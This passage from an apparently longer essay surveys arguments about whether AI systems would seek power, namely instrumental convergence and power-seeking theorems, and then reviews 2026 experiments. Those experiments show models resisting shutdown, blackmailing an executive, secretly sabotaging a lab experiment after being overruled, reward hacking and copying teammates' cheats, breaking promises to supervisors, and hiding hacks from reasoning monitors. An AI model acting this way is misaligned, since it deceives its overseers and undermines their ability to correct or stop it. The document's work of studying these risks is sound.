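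Heylighen's account of evolution supports the same reply. Natural selection had one criterion, success in leaving descendants, and it produced hunger, fear and curiosity. He describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of evolution's trial and error. Training for a single score might likewise produce a flexible mind with many rules of thumb, all shaped by that score.

Such a mind would probably be less relentless than Bostrom's paperclip-maker. Heylighen observes that competing motives keep one another in check, as when someone wants both to eat and to lose weight. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme versions of the story. But humans have many competing motives and have still driven other species to extinction. A machine could also do harm without removing every obstacle, just as a farmer can put down rat poison without foreseeing every threat to the crop.

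Heylighen gives a counterexample to his own view that plausibility keeps a model's intermediate steps harmless. He says a model trying to help a user who is about to lose their job might look for incriminating information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He thinks developers can prevent this with further training. But in his example, the model generates the blackmail plan because it is a plausible way to keep a job.

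### Long tasks and selection

In the 2019 exchange, LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance, and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective, so it could not invent new ways to achieve that objective. This was no longer true by 2026, when companies were training language models to work as AI agents, which plan, use software and change their approach over many hours. Heylighen's description of a model that does nothing between prompts fits a chatbot better than an agent.

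LeCun had also pointed out that the coffee robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of one cup, but the risk of being interrupted grows with the length of the task. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of being switched off each hour, it has a 1 per cent chance of failing a one-hour task for that reason, and about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing a hundred-hour task. An agent that cared only about finishing would therefore gain far more from avoiding interruption during the longer task. Mathematicians have tried to settle formally whether most goals also give a machine a reason to seek power.

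A goal given by a user would have much the same effect as one of the machine's own. A chatbot does nothing about a power cut, but an agent told to keep a website online might well try to restore the power or move the site to another computer. It would do this to carry out its instructions, without any wish to live.

Training could also turn a means into an end. LeCun thought that instrumental goals were much weaker than built-in ones, and cited as evidence that orangutans don't try to dominate each other. But evolution built in hunger because eating helped our ancestors leave descendants. Similarly, if agents finish more tasks when they hold on to passwords or work around people who interrupt them, reinforcement learning could make these habits automatic, and an agent might keep them even when they no longer helped. Training could just as well make stopping when asked a habit, if developers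 rewarded it.

Selection among AI systems might have similar effects without anyone training for them. Heylighen, who dismisses the usual stories of AI takeover, makes an exception for agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, those that spread best would become the most common, and they might begin to compete with people for electricity. Suppose one agent in a million has a quirk that lets it make 1 per cent more copies than the others in each round of copying. Agents with the quirk would equal the rest in number after about 1,390 rounds, or 58 days at one round an hour. Heylighen advises against giving agents the power to replicate.

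At present, people decide which systems to copy, and they favour the ones they find useful, much as breeders favoured tame dogs. But users also like an agent that finishes a job despite obstacles, and they may not notice how it did so. Developers could discard any agent that failed to stop when told to, but this would favour agents that stop during tests, and those agents might not always stop elsewhere.

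## Whether most goals would lead a machine to seek power

Russell's coffee robot protects itself only so that it can deliver the coffee. A robot that sorted post or watered a garden would have the same reason to protect itself, since it couldn't do its job while switched off. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. If the claim is true, people can predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goals.

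Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a machine with harmless goals could still do harm. Even a machine that only calculated digits of pi would benefit from using other people's computers. He expected advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he allowed that designers could prevent them. He also discussed exceptional cases in which a system would have reason to change its own goals.

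Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chances of achieving their goals, across a wide range of goals and situations. His list, which is close to Omohundro's, consists of survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these as power, because each makes an agent better able to get what it wants. The idea became a foundation of AI alignment research, although Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, observed that the empirical evidence for it was limited.

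### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this inference is too quick. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he separates three claims.

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

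An argument for existential risk needs the last of these. Thorstad explains the differences between them by comparing power with money. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money, but far fewer pursue it in ways that seriously harm others. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and most of us wouldn't want to even if we expected to succeed.

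A more ordinary reason not to pursue something useful is that doing so has drawbacks. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. A machine that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to make itself more intelligent. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that what counts as a drawback depends on what an agent wants, so nobody can say how few a machine would face without knowing its desires. He is right about effort that a machine might dislike, but greater ability would also make failure less likely, whatever the machine wanted.

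*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that whether power would help with most goals depends on what it means to promote a goal, for example whether making the goal more probable is enough. It finds that the existing accounts of promotion don't support a dangerous kind of convergence.

The bank comparison shows that the catastrophic claim doesn't follow from the claim about usefulness. The catastrophic claim could still be true, because concern for other people keeps Thorstad out of the bank, and a machine might have too little of it. But Thorstad points out that a system could be misaligned because it slightly overvalued people's drinking green tea, and it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. To be dangerous in the way the argument requires, a machine would have to care far too little about people losing control, or want something else so much that this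 outweighed the loss.

The second kind of error could stay hidden while the stakes were small. Suppose a machine values each paperclip at 1 point and deducts 5,000 points for taking a power station from the people who run it. If the station would let it make 1,000 more paperclips, it leaves the station alone. If it later finds a way to make 10,000 with the same electricity, it takes the station, although its values haven't changed. Thorstad doubts that present training would produce such drastic errors, and he thinks people who predict a catastrophe have yet to show that it would.

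### The value of keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with mathematics. They usually ask what to expect from an agent if nobody knew anything about its goals. Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among *n* other outcomes. The value it places on each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

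If staying on leads to *n* possible outcomes, being switched off leads to one, and the machine values each outcome at random, then all *n* + 1 outcomes have the same chance of being its favourite. It therefore prefers staying on with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 1/2 if staying on leads to one outcome, 3/4 if it leads to three and 9/10 if it leads to nine. With nine, the machine usually stays on because the best of nine random numbers is usually higher than a tenth random number.

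Developers, however, don't choose goals at random. Suppose training makes the machine value being switched off at 0.95, while the other values remain random. Each of the other outcomes has a 95 per cent chance of being worth less than that, so the machine prefers to stay on with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If training instead gives 0.95 to a task that the machine can do only if it stays on, it prefers being switched off only when that is worth more than the task and every other outcome, which has a probability of (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/*n*. The table shows how often the machine prefers to stay on.

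| Outcomes open if it stays on | All values random | Being switched off worth 0.95 | Assigned task worth 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 75% | 14% | 95% |
| 9 | 90% | 37% | 96% |

Training can therefore matter much more than the number of options. A machine that has learned to accept being switched off usually does so, although a large number of options can still outweigh the training. If staying on leads to 100 outcomes with random values, the machine prefers to stay on more than 99 per cent of the time. To prevent this, developers would also have to lower the value the machine places on those outcomes.

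A machine trained to do a job almost always prefers to stay on, but often because it wants to finish that job. When nine outcomes are available, it prefers the assigned task to all the others 63 per cent of the time. Wanting to stay on for this reason is a kind of power-seeking, but it is very different from wanting to control the world.

### What most reward functions favour

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result. They used Markov decision processes, the kind of model in which Russell described the coffee robot. A reward function gives the agent's reward in each situation, and an optimal agent acts to get as much reward as possible. They defined a situation's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, on average, across many reward functions. In the example above, the best of *n* random values also averages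 *n*/(*n* + 1), so a far-sighted machine about to choose among nine lasting outcomes has a power of 0.9. A machine already switched off has a power of 0.5.

The theorem starts from any reward function, without assuming the rewards are random, and considers every way of shuffling the rewards among the situations. Suppose there are three lasting outcomes, one of which is being switched off, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign them. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of these, and one of the outcomes where the machine stays on has it in the other four. The split would be the same for any three different rewards.

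Turner and colleagues showed that this holds much more widely for agents that maximise long-run average reward. Roughly, if one choice's lasting outcomes include a relabelled copy of all the other's, the first choice never loses such a vote. If it also leads to something extra that some agent would want, it wins for at least some sets of rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

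The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Turner's informal explanation, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes an agent that can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. With random rewards, an agent that cares only about the next moment is as likely to take the candy as to wait. An agent that cares mainly about its final state will wait in two cases out of three. In Turner's counterexample to the idea that more power is always more attractive, the rewards are drawn from a skewed distribution, and about 91 per cent of agents prefer a dead end to a position that still offers a choice.

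Turner and colleagues proved their theorem for optimal agents in finite, fully observable worlds, but trained systems are rarely optimal. They conjectured, but didn't prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later extended the result to many agents that are not optimal, as long as changing some setting can redirect them from one goal to another.

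In May 2023, Turner added a note to the informal explanation, calling its narrow technical claims correct but the explanation itself "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner wrote that it gives a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do in reinforcement learning. In Turner's later view, rewards shape what a system learns to do without necessarily making it want the rewards themselves.

### Three objections to the theorem

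Thorstad accepts the mathematics but thinks it doesn't show that a machine would try to disempower humanity. It shows only that a machine already trying to do so would have reason to avoid being switched off, which would explain why people couldn't easily stop it. In Turner's sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to help people or save the whales.

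He next objects that a small change to the model reverses the result. Suppose engineers replace the single outcome of being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and staying outside leads to nine, a machine with random values will find its favourite state in Dreamland 91 per cent of the time. If the theorem predicts behaviour well, engineers could therefore remove the danger by telling machines about Dreamland. But if a clever machine would regard the Dreamland states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what machines will do.

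The second answer is more plausible, and it weakens any argument that relies only on counting. But it doesn't weaken Russell's argument, because a robot in Dreamland can't deliver coffee.

Thorstad also questions whether we can learn anything about actual goals by shuffling them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. It would be silly to conclude that Thorstad had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal. His genes and upbringing did not assign his values at random, and he sees no reason to think that training would assign a machine's that way.

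Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is right that counting can't settle how hard finding one would be. But he assumes that a superintelligence would learn morality well enough to prefer being switched off to disempowering humanity, and a machine could learn what morality requires without caring about it.

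### More choices without more power

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that the desires of a superintelligence he calls Sia would be random. Sia's desires can be represented by giving a number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers have the same average, are as likely to fall above that average as below it, and are independent of one another. If Sia has to make a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is seizing every computer on Earth and the other is doing nothing.

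Gallow does find three tendencies. One is that Sia, when choosing among several actions, is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An action certain to lead to one outcome is worth as much as that outcome, while a coin toss between two outcomes is worth their average. Averages are less often extreme, so an action with a certain outcome is more often the best of several, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small, as in an example with three actions where Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

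Sia also tends to choose actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a chance to take one of nine others. By the same calculation as before, today's prize is its favourite in only one case out of ten. The third tendency, to keep its present desires, often arises in a similar way. Suppose Sia will choose between tea and coffee, and a change of desires would guarantee that it chose tea. Changing its desires leads to one possible future, and keeping them leaves two. In two cases out of three, Sia's favourite of these three futures is one where it kept its desires.

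These tendencies can favor risking death over staying safe. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Sia is much more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices. The same tendency might make Sia less likely to kill everyone, since other people often force us to make decisions and Sia could face fewer choices without them. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains some grains of truth but is "mostly false".

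Gallow's conclusion depends heavily on the independence of Sia's desires. Sia might love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate a world with 1,001. An agent like that has little use for resources in general, because there is nothing it reliably wants more of. A machine trained to do useful work would probably have more orderly desires. If it wants to cure one disease, it may well want to cure two, and extra money and computers would help. But this is an assumption about what training produces, and Gallow mainly argues that such assumptions need evidence. He calls for empirical research into what future AI systems will want, if they want anything.

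### When great power is within reach

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, defends part of the convergence thesis. Tarsney describes an agent moving through a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes. Each path ends in one of a limited number of outcomes. Any plan the agent follows gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

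A utility function, which measures how much the agent values each outcome, counts as random if the process that generates it favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of values, and has no chance of making all outcomes equally valuable. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent.

Suppose one position is more powerful than another in the sense that it offers every lottery the other offers, and some more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries would let the agent improve on whatever it could get otherwise, it is almost certain to choose that position, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, which would have much the same result as its destruction, or it can do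 something else. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Most real choices are harder to compare, because each closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose, for example, that there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

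| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Easily pleased agent** (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Fussy agent** (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants the power to avoid the bad outcome, while the fussy agent wants the power to bring about the good one. Predicting which option a random agent is more likely to choose therefore requires knowing which kind is more common.

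This difficulty disappears if an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The easily pleased agent and the fussy agent would both get their favourite outcome, and neither could do better. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but coming very close would be almost as good. Convergence therefore predicts more about machines that have a real chance of near-absolute power. It predicts much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much and trying to get it is risky.

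Whether a machine tried to take power would still depend on its chance of success and on what it could get without trying. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 1 to a machine and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the machine expects 0.9 from continuing to cooperate, it will try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If it expects only 0.3, a chance above 30 per cent is enough. A machine might therefore cooperate while it was weak and stop once it became stronger, even if its goals stayed the same. It might also never try, if training had made it averse to seeking power. Tarsney allows for this, though he thinks that someone who knew nothing about a machine's goals would have no more reason to expect such an aversion than an attraction to power.

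A machine can gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one of them could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. A machine with goals that people opposed would be in the same position, and would have reason to limit what those people could do.

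We therefore have good reason to expect some tendency to seek power in machines that plan far ahead, and a stronger tendency in machines that could overpower everyone else. Nobody has proved that trained systems would seek power to the point of catastrophe. The theorems describe agents with shuffled or random goals, and developers are trying to give machines much better ones. The lack of a proof would be reassuring only if developers could be very confident of succeeding. Tarsney writes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

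## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows

Unlike theorems about random goals, experiments on trained systems give some idea of which goals training produces. If intelligence by itself made minds benign, language models should behave better as they become more capable. If the orthogonality thesis is right, their behaviour should depend on how developers train them, and a more capable model could behave worse than its predecessor.

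### Understanding what people mean

In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that language models had made AI much easier to align. They defined a language agent as a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan and act, and that stores its goals and beliefs as ordinary sentences. Its owner can ask for dinner in plain words without adding that the cat must not be cooked, because the model can already interpret the request sensibly. The owner can also read the stored sentences to find out what the agent is trying to do.

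Thorstad uses their argument against a story by Russell, who imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the machine has given every living person several kinds of tumour because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he called far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and said it would want to "save lives efficiently, not to create unnecessary harm".

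GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood the instruction much as a person would. Stories in which a machine ruins us by taking our words too literally now look dated. The answer is much weaker evidence of what the model would do. Thorstad named the atrocity himself, so the model only had to recognise it, and it was describing its conduct in a conversation, with no trials to run. Someone who knew what people call wrong but didn't care about it could have given the same answer.

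Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, is a better test of conduct. Thorstad mentions a simple system that developers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. He expects models that understand people's goals to exploit such mistakes in scoring much less. Yet *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the evaluator METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger OpenAI model than GPT-4o. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, although GPT-5.6 Sol could surely have explained what the tasks were for.

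### Temptations in ordinary work

Google has published some of the best evidence for the benign view. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) describes how the company tested its Gemini models by hiding opportunities to scheme in coding tasks from its own alignment research. In one task, described in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the model reviews an upgrade to software that detects scheming in models like itself. A scheming model would have a reason to weaken that software. The Gemini models didn't scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the researchers' prompts encouraged them to pursue goals more actively or gave them a hidden goal.

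The models therefore had enough skill to attempt sabotage but, in these tests, lacked a goal that called for it. That is reassuring about their training, but it does not support the idea that skill brings good goals with it, since a few sentences in a prompt were enough to change how the models used their skill.

In another Google study, *Gram* (2026), Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs across 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to sabotage something. The researchers attributed many of these cases to "overeagerness", meaning that the models took a role or task too far. This behaviour is closer to that of Russell's coffee robot than to that of a machine with goals of its own.

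A low average rate of misbehaviour can still matter if agents do a great deal of work. An agent that misbehaved in 2 per cent of such situations would have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of doing so at least once in fifty. Agents should meet these situations less often in ordinary work, but unusual instructions can sharply change how often they misbehave. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), about 40 agents based on a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, attacked a real organisation's website when the research company Trajectory Labs told them never to give up on an impossible task.

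### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, the model that Thorstad questioned, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. When the researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers about a fifth of the time, while the original model never did. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

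The result depended on why the assistant wrote bad code. When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for flawed code for a computer security class, the broader misbehaviour didn't appear. From the original examples, the model had apparently learned something about being an assistant who harms people and applied it elsewhere.

Reward hacking can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues cite later experiments in which training on open reward hacking made models misbehave on unrelated prompts. Developers can reduce this misbehaviour by telling the model during training that the hack is allowed, much as Betley's users asked for flawed code, but this doesn't always work.

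These results weaken the claim that intelligence brings good values. A small amount of training made GPT-4o behave much worse, and nobody supposes it did so by making the model stupid or erasing what it knew about slavery. Most of the model's answers were still decent, though, and it showed no sign of a steady plan. The experiment also offers some hope, because good behaviour learned in one area might spread to others in the same way.

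### Pleasing the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores a model's behaviour. Suppose one model tries to do what its developers intend and another tries to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two models behave identically, so the developers cannot tell by observing them which one they have.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy had to learn what both authorities wanted because, in early trials, a model that learned only what one wanted often inferred that the others wanted the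 same. Its behaviour then didn't show whom it was trying to please.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
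|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the invented documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model far more honest. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar pattern. The researchers also tested morally unimportant choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more than the earlier ones, though the evidence was mixed on two of the sets. Tests of conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law showed much less change.

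In one example the researchers selected, the late version recalled in its written reasoning that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then made the promise while planning to break it. The model knew what its developers wanted, but that didn't determine what it did. Anyone who hopes that an AI will behave well because it understands what people want has to explain cases like this one.

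The model may have wanted reward for its own sake, or it may have pleased the grader to protect some other goal, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. OpenAI had not given these versions the safety training that its released models receive. Models that had practised reward hacking favoured the grader more strongly, though by very different amounts. On one question of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

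### Cheating by example

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's conduct can affect another's. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

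Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but not in this one. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

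Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. A warning from an honest teammate in the group's chat helped more. Where nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, the warning cut cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the same networks moved to a second problem, however, every agent followed the rule.

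The agents that cheated were no less intelligent than those that didn't, since all were copies of one model with the same instructions. They differed in what they had seen others do. Vaid thinks the word "accepted" worked as a kind of permission. Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, which supports this view. The record also showed agents how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly, which may explain why so many copied cheats that had failed.

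Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So a very capable model can follow a rule when its teammates break it, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason. But the ranking doesn't show that any company's models are reliably less likely to cheat. In another 2026 study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

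### Blackmail and sabotage in invented companies

Anthropic published its best-known tests of this kind in 2025. In one of them, an AI agent with access to an invented company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers designed the story so that blackmail was the obvious way to prevent the shutdown and little else was likely to work. Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. Models from other companies also tried it, and in related scenarios some models leaked secrets or took actions that would have led to a death.

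Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. They looked for new failures and found several. In one scenario, an agent working in an AI laboratory objects to an experiment because the experiment would remove another model's ability to say that it withdraws its consent, and the project's leader overrules the agent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Most other models also interfered sometimes, but nearly always told the team.

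Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its colleagues in order to act on a moral objection, a reason an indifferent machine would not have had. Sekatskaya thought that a machine with good values might be obliged to disobey us, and this is a small example of what that could look like to a laboratory. The merit of the objection makes little difference to a team that wrongly believes its experiment has worked.

Obedience caused trouble in a different scenario. The founder of a failing company asked GPT-5.5 to send investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, and later to tidy a spreadsheet that recorded a $35,000 payment to himself. The model did both. In a second run, it recognised that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. In a third, it sent the figure, found more evidence, and then warned the investors, against the founder's orders. It is hard to say from these runs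 what GPT-5.5's values are, because it could see what was wrong but responded differently each time.

### Whether stronger models behave better

If capability improved values, each company's newer, stronger models should interfere less with their operators' work, or at least do less harm. The table gives the laboratory scenario's results for four successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, none of which interfered secretly. The last column gives the range of true rates consistent with 20 runs, at 95 per cent confidence.

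| Model | Runs with interference | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 22–61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 43–82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 11–47% |

The rate rises, drops and rises again. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, partly because the samples are small and partly because they refined the scenario by testing it on certain models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model might score well only because nobody had adapted the scenario to it.

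Britain's AI Security Institute found no steady improvement from one model to the next. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.6, continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6 and was more likely to produce output that misrepresented its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 didn't seem to share these problems. Among Google's models, Gemini 3.1 produced more reasoning about scheming than versions 3.0 and 2.5, according to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. The reader asked whether Gemini 3.1 was cleverer, less well aligned or more inclined to play a role. The explanation matters because a model can notice an opportunity to scheme without taking it.

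Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret. Companies normally change their safety training when they release a stronger model, so an improvement might be due to that training, as it probably was in the blackmail tests. The o3 experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of capability, because those versions had no safety training. As training went on, the model gave more weight to its grader's wishes but no more to its developers'. But this was a single training run, which made the model more capable by rewarding it for pleasing graders, so it can't show what effect greater intelligence would have if it were produced another way.

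### Contrived stories and models that notice them

Researchers write these stories in order to get a bad result, as many people object, and Lynch and colleagues say they deliberately searched for failures. We can't infer how often office software will blackmail anyone from a rate of 96 per cent in a story built around blackmail, but the result does show that the model's training hadn't ruled blackmail out. Small details can matter too. The reader who asked about Gemini 3.1 also pointed out that sabotage became less common when Google removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the instructions.

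Some misconduct has also happened outside tests. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer at a free software project after he turned down its contribution, to make him change his mind. Tests can miss problems as well as exaggerate them. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the think tank IST, notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before its staff began to use it widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards.

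A model might also realise that it is in a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the laboratory scenario might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Google's researchers found that suspecting a test could make a model behave better, but could also make it behave worse, because it sometimes concluded that the test measured its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass.

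A model can be aware that it is being tested without saying so. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in around 5 per cent of the training episodes sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore measure whether models can tell a test from real use, as well as how willing they are to sabotage safety research.

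Some kinds of training make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Google analysed a small training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent while its use of words about hacking fell by 61 per cent, so anyone judging the model by its stated intentions would have thought it was improving. The share of hacks it left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent over the run.

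The hardest objection to answer is that present systems may not resemble a superintelligence. Some of their misconduct looks like confusion or play-acting, which a more capable system might outgrow. Their good conduct may not last either. They behave well while people can retrain them, and Tarsney's argument about power allows for a machine that cooperates only while it is weak. Much of this good conduct also seems to come from imitating human writing. If developers come to rely more on reinforcement learning, a system's behaviour will depend more on what its graders reward.

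## Whether machines can surpass human intelligence and improve themselves

In December 2014, many scientists thought Hawking was worrying about a machine that nobody knew how to build. *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014) collected reactions from the days after his BBC interview. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, said that full AI was many decades away and certainly wouldn't arrive in his lifetime, because robots lacked common sense and coped badly with noise and clutter. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher in Paris, said Hawking had no evidence that technology would start to develop separately from people. Armstrong had noted that people had been predicting AI within 15 to 25 years since the field began in 1956.

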